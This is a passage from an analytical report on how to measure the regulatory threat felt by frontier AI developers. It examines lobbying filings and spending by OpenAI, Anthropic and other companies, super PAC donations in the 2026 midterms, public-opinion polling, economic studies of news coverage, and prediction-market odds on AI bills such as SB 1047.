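| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | $840,000 | Trump's order against state AI laws |
| Q1 2026 | $1,020,000 | $1,560,000 | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| Q2 2026 | $1,200,000 | $1,970,000 | Export controls on Anthropic's models |

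Before it had its own lobbyists, Anthropic spent $210,000 on outside ones in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. This total isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because it implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have included outside lobbying firms. Its growth rates are still useful if it counted the same way each time.

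These sums are small compared with what the larger technology companies spend. The next table is in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals for the first four companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. For 2026, the lower of two figures comes from Axios reporting, including *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the higher from Issue One, whose first-quarter list Tech Oversight (2026) republished.

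| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google or Alphabet | 13.1 | 2.9 or 4.1 | 3.6 or 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 or 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta remained far ahead in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But much of Meta's lobbying concerns child safety and privacy, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) links the industry's spending in spring 2026 to verdicts over harm to children. Meta's total is therefore a poor measure of how much it fears rules on dangerous AI capabilities.

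Google and Microsoft spent about as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, while OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google also trains frontier models, so a common threat of regulation should have affected it too. It may have responded without spending more, because it already had a large Washington office and could move lobbyists between subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to hire theirs.

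### Anthropic's filing, issue by issue

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter is unusually detailed. It uses seven general codes, from defence to health care, and repeats many of the same lines under several of them. Without the repeats there are 25 lines, which sort roughly as follows:

| Subject | Lines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, chips and copying of models | 6 | AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act |
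| Defence, intelligence and procurement | 5 | The annual defence bill, Pentagon purchasing |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 | Workforce Transparency Act |
| Mixed security matters | 3 | AI "reliability", cybersecurity, critical infrastructure |
| Energy, health care and the federal budget | 3 | Power supply for AI |
| General AI rules | 2 | "Legislation, Regulations and Standards"; "Oversight" |
| Children and chatbots | 2 | GUARD Act, KIDS Act |

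Only two of the 25 lines are clearly about general rules for AI, or five if the mixed security lines are counted. Six are about export controls, and some of those may concern controls Anthropic wanted, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China, as well as any that restricted its own models. Copyright does not appear in any of the lines.

These shares don't show how the money was divided. The "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" line could cover one meeting or most of the quarter's work. It could also cover Anthropic's reported efforts to promote its own bill on frontier models, since an unintroduced draft has no bill number to list. Congress.wiki handles the problem by dividing each filing's amount evenly among its issues. If it divided Anthropic's $1.97 million by general issue code, health care and the computer industry would each receive about $280,000, although health care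 has one line and the computer industry has 25.

Changes between filings are more informative. Spending rose by 26% from the first quarter to the second, which on its own would have looked like the company's continued growth. But the reports also went from naming three numbered bills to naming 12, and the lobbyists, who had contacted Congress and the White House in the first quarter, added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second. Commerce imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models on 12 June, so at least some of the new contact was probably about them.

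OpenAI's filings are less specific. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 describes $890,000 of lobbying in phrases such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright" and names no bills, although there was an attempt that quarter to attach federal preemption to the annual defence bill. Reports from outside firms can fill some of the gaps. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from an earlier engagement, including one on AI accountability and another on federal agencies' management of AI risks.

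### Why a company might spend more

The timing of Anthropic's spending doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation that the companies felt threatened. Its spending rose most, in dollars, in the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, Congress was considering blocking state AI laws, which would have reduced the regulatory threat. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. No federal safety law looked likely to pass in either quarter. The export controls of June 2026 came with only 18 days left in the quarter, too late to explain much of that quarter's record spending.

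Companies may also lobby to win business. Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its later lobbying filings list funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI research programme. OpenAI needs power and permits for data centres, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) links its new lobbyists to fights over both. A company would have reason to lobby on these subjects even if it saw no chance of a safety law.

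In 2025, while the government was deciding whether Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China, the company spent about seven times as much on lobbying as it had in 2024. Restrictions on those sales already existed, and Nvidia wanted fewer of them. Its spending therefore measures the cost of an existing rule more than the expected cost of a future one.

Figures for the whole industry mix such motives even more. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Some represented defence contractors like Honeywell, which added AI to existing lobbying for military budgets, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

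Counts of AI lobbying revenue are also hard to compare, even when they come from the same organisation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* called $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 a record for lobbying firms. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg Government analysis that found over $53 million for early 2026, up 36% in a year. That implies about $39 million for early 2025, which is more than the supposed record, so the two analyses must have counted different things.

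Company growth probably accounts for much of the rise in lobbying spending. A company that triples in size hires more people of every kind, including lobbyists. Anthropic had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and seven by the following spring. Their salaries would have kept its lobbying spending up even in a quarter when they had little to do.

Support for regulation is the hardest of these motives to handle because it can reverse the meaning of the figures. OpenAI and Google pushed for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $360,000 to $920,000 that quarter, while OpenAI's rose by only $60,000. If spending were used to measure perceived threat, Anthropic would appear much more alarmed than OpenAI by the prospect of regulation, even though it was lobbying to keep state regulation possible.

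David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would favour it over its competitors. If he is right, the cost C in the definition of threat may be negative for Anthropic, at least for some laws, because it would gain more in market share than it lost in compliance costs. If he is wrong and the company simply thinks the rules are needed, C is positive and it is lobbying for rules that will cost it money. Its spending is the same in both cases, so the spending can't be used to tell whether C is positive or negative.

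Even a company that opposes every law won't necessarily spend the most on lobbying when a law is most likely. As with forestalling, the value of lobbying depends on how much the company thinks it can change the odds of a law passing. If a law becomes so certain that lobbying couldn't stop or change it, spending might fall just when the threat is greatest.

### Correcting for size and direction

Dividing spending by revenue removes some of the effect of growth, and for OpenAI it reverses the trend. The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *OpenAI*, by the research firm Sacra.

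| | Lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $3.7 billion | $476 |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | $13.07 billion | $229 |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | $12.4 billion | $179 |

OpenAI spent more on lobbying each year, but by 2026 its spending relative to revenue had fallen by more than half. Lobbying doesn't need to grow in step with sales, because the same few lobbyists can represent a company with $4 billion in revenue or $13 billion, so the decline doesn't show that OpenAI felt less threatened. A better test would compare a developer's spending with an estimate of what is normal for a technology company of its size.

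These companies could also afford to spend far more on lobbying. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). POGO's $7.5 million for all three companies is less than 0.05% of that. Money probably doesn't limit their lobbying, so the amount they spend is a loose guide to how much they think is at stake.

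Researchers need a separate record of each company's position on each proposal, taken from letters and public statements, to tell whether it supported or opposed regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter. Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, and after legislators adopted many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A single label for each company, such as "pro-regulation", would miss changes like OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois frontier law in 2026 after it had opposed similar bills.

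The kind of rule a company supports is also worth recording. The Revolving Door Project notes that OpenAI backed President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. A company might support a voluntary scheme to forestall a binding one, so a researcher shouldn't code that support the same way as support for SB 53.

Public positions can be misleading, because a company may praise a bill in public and try to weaken it in private, or stay silent while its trade association opposes it. But they still show how the companies differed in the moratorium fight, which spending totals cannot do. A usable quarterly record would list each company's lobbying spending alongside its revenue, the specific bills it lobbied on, the agencies it contacted and its position on each bill that would bind frontier developers.

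### Does lobbying follow regulatory risk?

Hassan and colleagues, who measure political risk using companies' calls with investors, tested whether companies lobby more on a topic when their political risk on it rises. They split political risk into eight topics, such as health care and trade, and matched them to the issues in lobbying reports. When a company's risk on a topic rose by one standard deviation, the company was about 11% more likely to lobby on that topic in the next quarter. The comparison is within the same company and topic over time, so the result doesn't just reflect drug companies always talking about health care and always lobbying on it.

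That result supports using lobbying as a proxy for perceived threat, but more for the choice of issues than for total spending. It also suggests that lobbying lags, so a threat that emerges in May might not appear in the record until the third-quarter report, due in October.

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) gives a reason for caution about lobbying totals. It followed American companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that about 92% of those that lobbied in one year did so again in the next. Starting to lobby is also expensive. When the yearly cap on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers fell sharply, companies that depended on those visas started to lobby on immigration, but mostly if they were already lobbying on something else.

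The case resembles the contrast between Google and the newer companies. When a threat appears, established lobbyists shift their existing work to the new issue. Newcomers first have to set up a lobbying operation, so their spending totals rise for years whether or not the threat grows. Neither study concerns AI, and the tests could not be repeated on frontier developers with much confidence because there are only two newcomers, whose records start in 2023 and 2024.

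Some lobbying also happens after a threatened regulation becomes law. Hye Young You showed in *Ex Post Lobbying* (2017) that interest groups do a significant share of their lobbying on a bill after Congress has passed it, while agencies decide how to apply it. For AI developers, that spending would count as preparing for regulation or shaping it, not forestalling it.

### Sacramento and Brussels

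OpenAI's federal lobbying spending fell from $480,000 to $430,000 in the third quarter of 2024, when SB 1047 was in its final stages in California. Federal reports did not cover the fight over the bill because it took place in Sacramento.

California has its own disclosure system, which requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their total spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill or which position they took. Google, for example, was also fighting a bill that summer that would have made it pay news publishers, so its Sacramento total would overstate its concern about SB 1047. Reports for July through September were due at the end of October, a month after the veto.

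Letters provided quicker evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August letters appeared more than a month before the governor's decision, and each was dated and gave the company's position and reasons. Legislative committees also publish analyses that list a bill's registered supporters and opponents, so researchers can track changes between stages. These records show who had noticed the bill and when, although a company that stayed quiet may have been relying on a trade group.

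State and federal lobbying can also be part of the same effort. A lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* described clients working at the federal level while playing "Whac-a-Mole" in the states. Some federal spending on preemption is therefore a response to state bills, even though the report lists no state bill.

In the European Union, organisations that lobby report their costs for a past financial year as a range in the Transparency Register, so the entries can't show when a company reacted to a particular event. The European Commission's lists of meetings are more useful for this, because commissioners and their advisers have to disclose each meeting with a lobbyist, including its subject, within about two weeks.

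Documents from those contacts can be even better evidence. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 after a freedom of information request. OpenAI filed its first in-house lobbying report in Washington a year after sending the paper, so a series built only from US reports would show no concern about regulation when the company was already trying to narrow the AI Act. Altman was publicly calling for regulation in the month before Perrigo's article.

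### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave to industry-linked super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 midterms. In April, Issue One had put the total for the wider technology industry above $190 million. Either figure is many times what OpenAI and Anthropic have ever reported spending on lobbying.

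*As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025) reports that investors including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman put an initial $100 million into Leading the Future, which favours light regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Adding the two sums would treat efforts to prevent regulation and efforts to bring it about as the same response.

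In a New York congressional primary, groups linked to Anthropic supported Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, with a $10 million effort, while Leading the Future campaigned against him. Bores lost. Attacking a bill's sponsor can lower the odds of future laws if it makes other legislators more cautious, and a company might value that more than defeating any one bill.

It is also hard to tell whose perception these donations reflect. Brockman gave his own money, and investors in Leading the Future hold stakes in many AI companies. Their donations are evidence of what the industry's wealthy backers expected, and only indirectly of what OpenAI expected as a company. Anthropic's donations are easier to interpret because they came from the company itself.

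Super PACs did respond quickly to the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state laws on 1 July 2025. Leading the Future announced itself in late August, and Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs of its own in the same quarter. OpenAI's lobbying also rose by 48% that quarter, but outsiders couldn't see the rise until the company reported it in October. The election calendar could explain the super PACs' timing almost as well, since groups that want to influence a midterm need to start raising money about a year before. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same approach successfully in 2024.

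Anthropic sent a second $20 million to Public First Action in late July 2026, about six weeks after the June export controls. The payment was ten times what the company had spent on lobbying in the previous quarter. But the November general election was little more than three months away, and much of the money was still unspent in September, so it is difficult to say whether the company was reacting to the export controls or preparing for the election.

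Lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Gold reports that AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust that quarter. One possible reason is that competitors who agree to slow down together may need assurance that they aren't breaking competition law. If so, some of the extra lobbying resulted from a planned safeguard, and a researcher who took it as a sign of regulatory threat would have cause and effect reversed.

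Dated letters and lists of registered opponents show reactions to a specific bill sooner than federal lobbying totals do. Super PAC donations can also change quickly, and by far larger amounts, but they depend on elections as well as threats and concern the general direction of policy over several years. They also can't be used to measure the threat developers perceived when the first safety frameworks appeared, two years before the AI industry had a super PAC of this kind.

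## Public opinion

Pollsters were asking Americans about AI by 2021, two years before the first safety framework, so polls cover the early period that lobbying and securities filings mostly miss. But public opinion indicates regulatory threat only if the public wants rules for AI, enough people care about the subject to vote on it, legislators notice, and companies expect them to act as a result. There is plenty of evidence that people want rules, but much less for the other conditions.

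### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked the same question in six surveys: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The samples ranged from about 3,500 to about 11,000 adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results in percentages:

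| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise in public concern came in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies made their first voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic published its safety framework that September, so concern and safeguards rose at about the same time. But this is a single jump, and ChatGPT could have caused both increases. From 2023 to 2026, concern barely changed, while developers published and revised many more frameworks.

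Although the total stayed flat, concern rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. A legislator who depends on older voters may therefore have seen concern fall in those years.

In the Bentley-Gallup series, by contrast, attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Neither series directly measures demand for safety law. People may be concerned mainly about their jobs, for instance. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

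### Support for regulation depends on the question

Questions about regulation have shorter histories and more varied wording. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 adults said in October 2026 that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found 65% early in the year, and a June poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service, found 45%. Support for regulation is unlikely to have dropped by 20 points and then risen by 31 within a year. The Center Square asked about the amount of regulation, and 23% of voters answered that it was about right.

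The table also includes results from two compilations, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), and from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

| What people agreed with | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security should be subject to rules | Gallup, 2025, from Public Citizen | 97% |
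| AI guardrails are important | Quinnipiac, September 2026, from EconoTimes | 91% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac, September 2026, from EconoTimes | 86% |
| Rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower | Gallup, 2025, from Public Citizen | 80% |
| The government is doing too little to regulate AI | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | 76% |
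| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nearly 75% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, early 2026 | 65% |
| There is too little government regulation of AI | The Center Square, June 2026 | 45% |

Mentioning slower development reduced support surprisingly little, by 5 points in the Quinnipiac poll and 17 in Gallup's, although the questions differed in other ways too. Mentioning China doesn't seem to change much either. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development.

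Questions about the pace of AI vary less. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63% of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of 2,140 adults gave a similar answer in September. Other polls in 2026 range from half of voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*) to 71% of Americans (TechRadar, *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*). The gap between these last two polls is much larger than any change over time between the Pew and AP-NORC figures.

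Secondhand reports of a poll can change the meaning of its question. When Pew asked about future regulation of AI, 58% of people were more worried that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* instead reports that 58% told Pew in 2024 that the government had not gone far enough.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, the reverse of 2024, so the answers probably depend partly on who is president. When Pew asked about trust instead, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

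Despite these differences, the polls all show a preference for more regulation. Even in The Center Square's poll, more than three times as many voters said there was too little regulation as said there was too much. A researcher can safely conclude that most Americans with an opinion want more rules, but measuring change requires repeated surveys that use the same question and the same kind of sample.

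### Few people vote on AI

Salience is how much people care about an issue, as distinct from which side they take. It also depends heavily on the question:

| Question | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The country's most important problem, in the respondent's own words | Gallup, April to October 2026 | 1% or less |
| What drove your vote | Cygnal, November 2026 | 1% |
| Is data-centre construction extremely important to your vote? | Gallup, October 2026 | 30% |
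| Is AI among the most important issues in your vote? | AP-NORC, October 2026 | 35% |
| How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% extremely or very |

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is the most demanding because people have to think of the issue themselves. The closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% in those months. Fox News raised the subject for its respondents. In the AP-NORC poll, people could name several issues, and 85% named the economy. The Cygnal figure comes from the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whom Mills (2026) quotes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents still placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies.

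An election example shows why salience matters to legislators. Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate because of AI, and 75% of them want more rules. A candidate who supports rules, running against one who opposes them, gains 0.75% of the vote and loses 0.25%, a net gain of half a point. If support for rules among those voters rose to 85%, the net gain would be 0.7 points. If support stayed at 75% but 5% of voters chose based on AI, the net gain would be 2.5 points. Support is already high and has little room to grow, while salience could increase several times over.

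Public support for regulating AI is high in every month, so it doesn't explain the timing of safeguards well. Developers adopted many of them in bursts, such as those around the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul summit of 2024. High support may still be a precondition, because it makes legislators more willing to act when an accident or a new bill draws attention to AI. The salience of AI can rise and fall quickly enough to explain the bursts, at least in principle.

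Gallup's monthly question could not test that idea well. In a survey of about 1,000 adults, 1% is ten people, so a change of a few people could be chance. The figure stayed at 1% or less through the export controls on Anthropic's models in June and the election campaign, both of which mattered a great deal to the companies. Questions that prompt people with a list of issues give larger numbers, but pollsters haven't asked them every month since 2021.

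### How far legislators follow opinion

Political scientists disagree about how much influence public opinion has on policy. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often on salient issues. This doesn't prove that opinion caused the changes, since politicians can lead opinion as well as follow it.

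Martin Gilens and Page found that the public had much less influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and compared the preferences of average citizens with those of affluent people and interest groups. After controlling for the preferences of the other two groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent effect. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. That rate is still far higher than the 3% chance that an average bill in Congress becomes law, partly because many bills can propose the same change and pollsters tend to ask about proposals already under discussion.

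The safety laws that bind frontier developers in the United States are state laws, so state policy matters more to them. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 issues in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though the match was closer on salient issues. A company that knew this research would have given less weight to the finding that 76% want more regulation, but watched closely for signs that voters were starting to care more about the issue.

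The best sign so far concerns data centres. In November 2026 opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. An adviser to Democratic campaigns interpreted this as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen the governors' own polls.

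These votes could cost AI developers a lot of money by delaying the data centres they need. But a rule about water use or electricity bills gives a company no reason to test its models for dangerous capabilities, unless it also worries that angry voters will soon want other rules. A measure of public pressure on AI that included opposition to data centres would have risen sharply in 2026 without necessarily indicating a greater threat of safety laws.

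Legislators also have trouble telling which party would benefit from regulating AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. AP-NORC found the parties almost level that month, with 23% trusting Democrats, 21% trusting Republicans and 39% trusting neither. Either party could gain voters by taking up the issue, but neither can be confident that it will.

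### Whether companies pay attention

There is direct evidence that one developer took public opinion seriously by 2026. That August, CNBC reported that Anthropic's then-unpublished prospectus would list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*). Gizmodo contrasts this with SpaceX's prospectus, which apparently did not mention opposition to AI itself.

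Public hostility can hurt a company without any new law, because customers can leave and towns can refuse building permits. A warning about backlash is therefore only partly evidence of perceived regulatory threat. The warning also came three years after the first safety frameworks. The industry's spending on the 2026 elections is better evidence that the funders thought voters could affect regulation, but it is just as recent.

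### Television news and heating oil

Economists have used news coverage to measure political pressure when polls were too infrequent. *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm* (Erfle and McMillan, 1990), the oil study that Ellison and Wolfram describe, used the amount of television coverage of the 1979 energy crisis.

Erfle and McMillan studied home heating oil and the residual fuel oil used mostly by power stations and factories. The government did not control the price of either fuel. For each, they compared the major companies' prices with those of less visible competitors, and only the relative price of heating oil responded to coverage. A general rise in costs should have affected both fuels, so political pressure is a more likely explanation. Voters would notice the price of heating oil, and holding it down was a cheap way to avoid their anger.

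A companion paper, *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1989), compared domestic and foreign companies selling heating oil in the United States. News coverage affected the domestic companies' prices but not the foreign companies', as one would expect if American companies had more to fear from federal regulation.

The credibility of the threat mattered as well. Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, used different kinds of television coverage to measure public demand for regulation, other demands on legislators' attention, and whether someone outside the industry could be blamed. Large, visible companies held down their diesel prices when coverage of the industry was heavy. They did so less when the government was busy with other problems, or when unrest in the Middle East gave them another explanation for high prices.

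### Using news coverage for AI

News stories are dated to the day, and outlets' archives go back well before 2019. A researcher could count the stories about AI harms or regulation that a fixed set of outlets published each week and divide by all the stories those outlets published that week. Dividing adjusts for competing news. Sixty such stories out of 4,000 would be 1.5%, but the same 60 in a week when a war had pushed the total to 6,000 would be only 1%.

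The comparison between fuels also has a rough equivalent in AI. Parents can see whether a chatbot has parental controls, but hardly any voter would notice whether a developer had tested if its model could help someone make a pathogen. If companies added more parental controls after news coverage but did no more pathogen tests, they would probably be responding to public pressure. It would be harder to tell whether they feared legislators or losing customers, since the parents are both voters and customers.

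Public visibility can't fully explain why companies show restraint. In the oil studies, the most visible companies showed the most restraint, but Anthropic published the first safety framework when OpenAI was much better known. Even in 2026, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

News coverage has a serious weakness as a measure of public pressure because companies help to create it. Erfle and McMillan (1989), in *Determinants of Network News Coverage of the Oil Industry*, found that coverage of oil companies rose and fell with changes in fuel prices, which the coverage was supposed to influence. AI developers attract coverage by releasing models, and Persily thinks that executives' warnings about jobs and other risks have added to public anxiety. New safeguards also make news, so if a company publishes a framework on Monday and 30 articles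 about it appear by Friday, the weekly data will show pressure and safeguards rising together. Using coverage from earlier weeks and leaving out stories about safeguards would remove some of this error.

Some causes would still affect both news and companies. A powerful new model could alarm journalists and a developer's own safety staff in the same week. Baloria and Heese, in *Effects of Media Slant*, addressed this problem by studying the spread of Fox News in the late 1990s, when neighbouring towns got the channel in different years for reasons that had little to do with local companies. Frontier developers have no comparable differences in exposure, because nearly all of them face the same national news on the same day.

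### Safeguards can change opinion

Reverse causation is a problem for polls as well as for news. In the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that modest voluntary programs can reduce demand for stricter rules among voters, activists and officials. They recruited the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon, and the issues included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

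*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) came close to the opposite result. It tested whether corporate action might reduce support for a law by suggesting that companies have the problem under control, or increase support by drawing attention to a problem that needs regulating. Two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

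The difference may come from the laws the two teams asked about. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked about regulation much stricter than companies' modest voluntary steps. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted, and a company's adoption of a practice is good evidence that the practice is affordable. If that explanation is right, a published AI safety framework might reduce support for licensing frontier models while increasing support for a law like SB 53, which requires developers to publish frameworks. A poll that asked only about "more regulation" could then show no change.

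Both teams also told people about the voluntary action, but probably few members of the public have heard of a safety framework. The effect on national polls may therefore be small, which would fit Pew's flat results since 2023. Legislators and activists are much more likely to know what the companies have done. If frameworks have reduced demand for stricter laws, the drop has probably been among these two groups, and a survey of the general public would miss it.

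## Forecasts, share prices, internal documents and experiments

Polls show what voters want, but a developer acts on what it thinks legislators will do. Some kinds of evidence deal with expectations directly, though often the expectations are someone else's:

| Evidence | Whose expectation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Betting and forecasting sites | Traders and forecasters | The probability of a law |
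| Share prices | Investors | Changes in probability times cost |
| Public statements and letters | The company's, as presented to an audience | The direction of the threat, rarely its size |
| Internal documents | The writer's | Probability or cost, sometimes in numbers |
| Experiments | Managers who read about a rule | How information changes their plans |

### Odds on AI bills

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who puts it at 20% expects to gain by selling. Trading moves the price until buying and selling balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance. Very low prices are less reliable. A trader who knows a 3-cent contract is worth 1 cent can expect to earn only about 2% by betting against it,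 and may have to wait months for the money.

Struct, a site that displays trading data, lists 519 traders and $554,000 of volume for a question about SB 1047 on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Manifold, which uses play money, had a question titled *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* At some point before his deadline, it showed a 17% chance that he would sign the bill, a 77% chance of a veto, and a 6% chance that he would do neither. A California bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, so these figures imply a 23% chance that the bill would become law.

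If the final bill would have cost a developer $70 million, the threat at those odds was about $16 million. At one stage some forecasters thought the odds were about even, which would have made the threat about $35 million. The person who asked *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* on a forum pointed out that a typical bill had only a 15% chance of a veto. One reply was that Newsom wanted to be president and would personally take the blame for signing.

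A researcher using forecasts needs the full history of the odds and should use the last figure from before each event. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) drew 118 forecasters and shows a 1% chance, but it stayed open until 30 September, the day after the veto, so that figure doesn't show what forecasters expected in August.

Odds on later laws come from smaller markets. The state figures below are from Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which also shows the odds on a related question about New York. The federal figures are Polymarket prices that the data site Orrery collected in *The market moved* and on its page for the same question.

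| Law | Odds | Date of the odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
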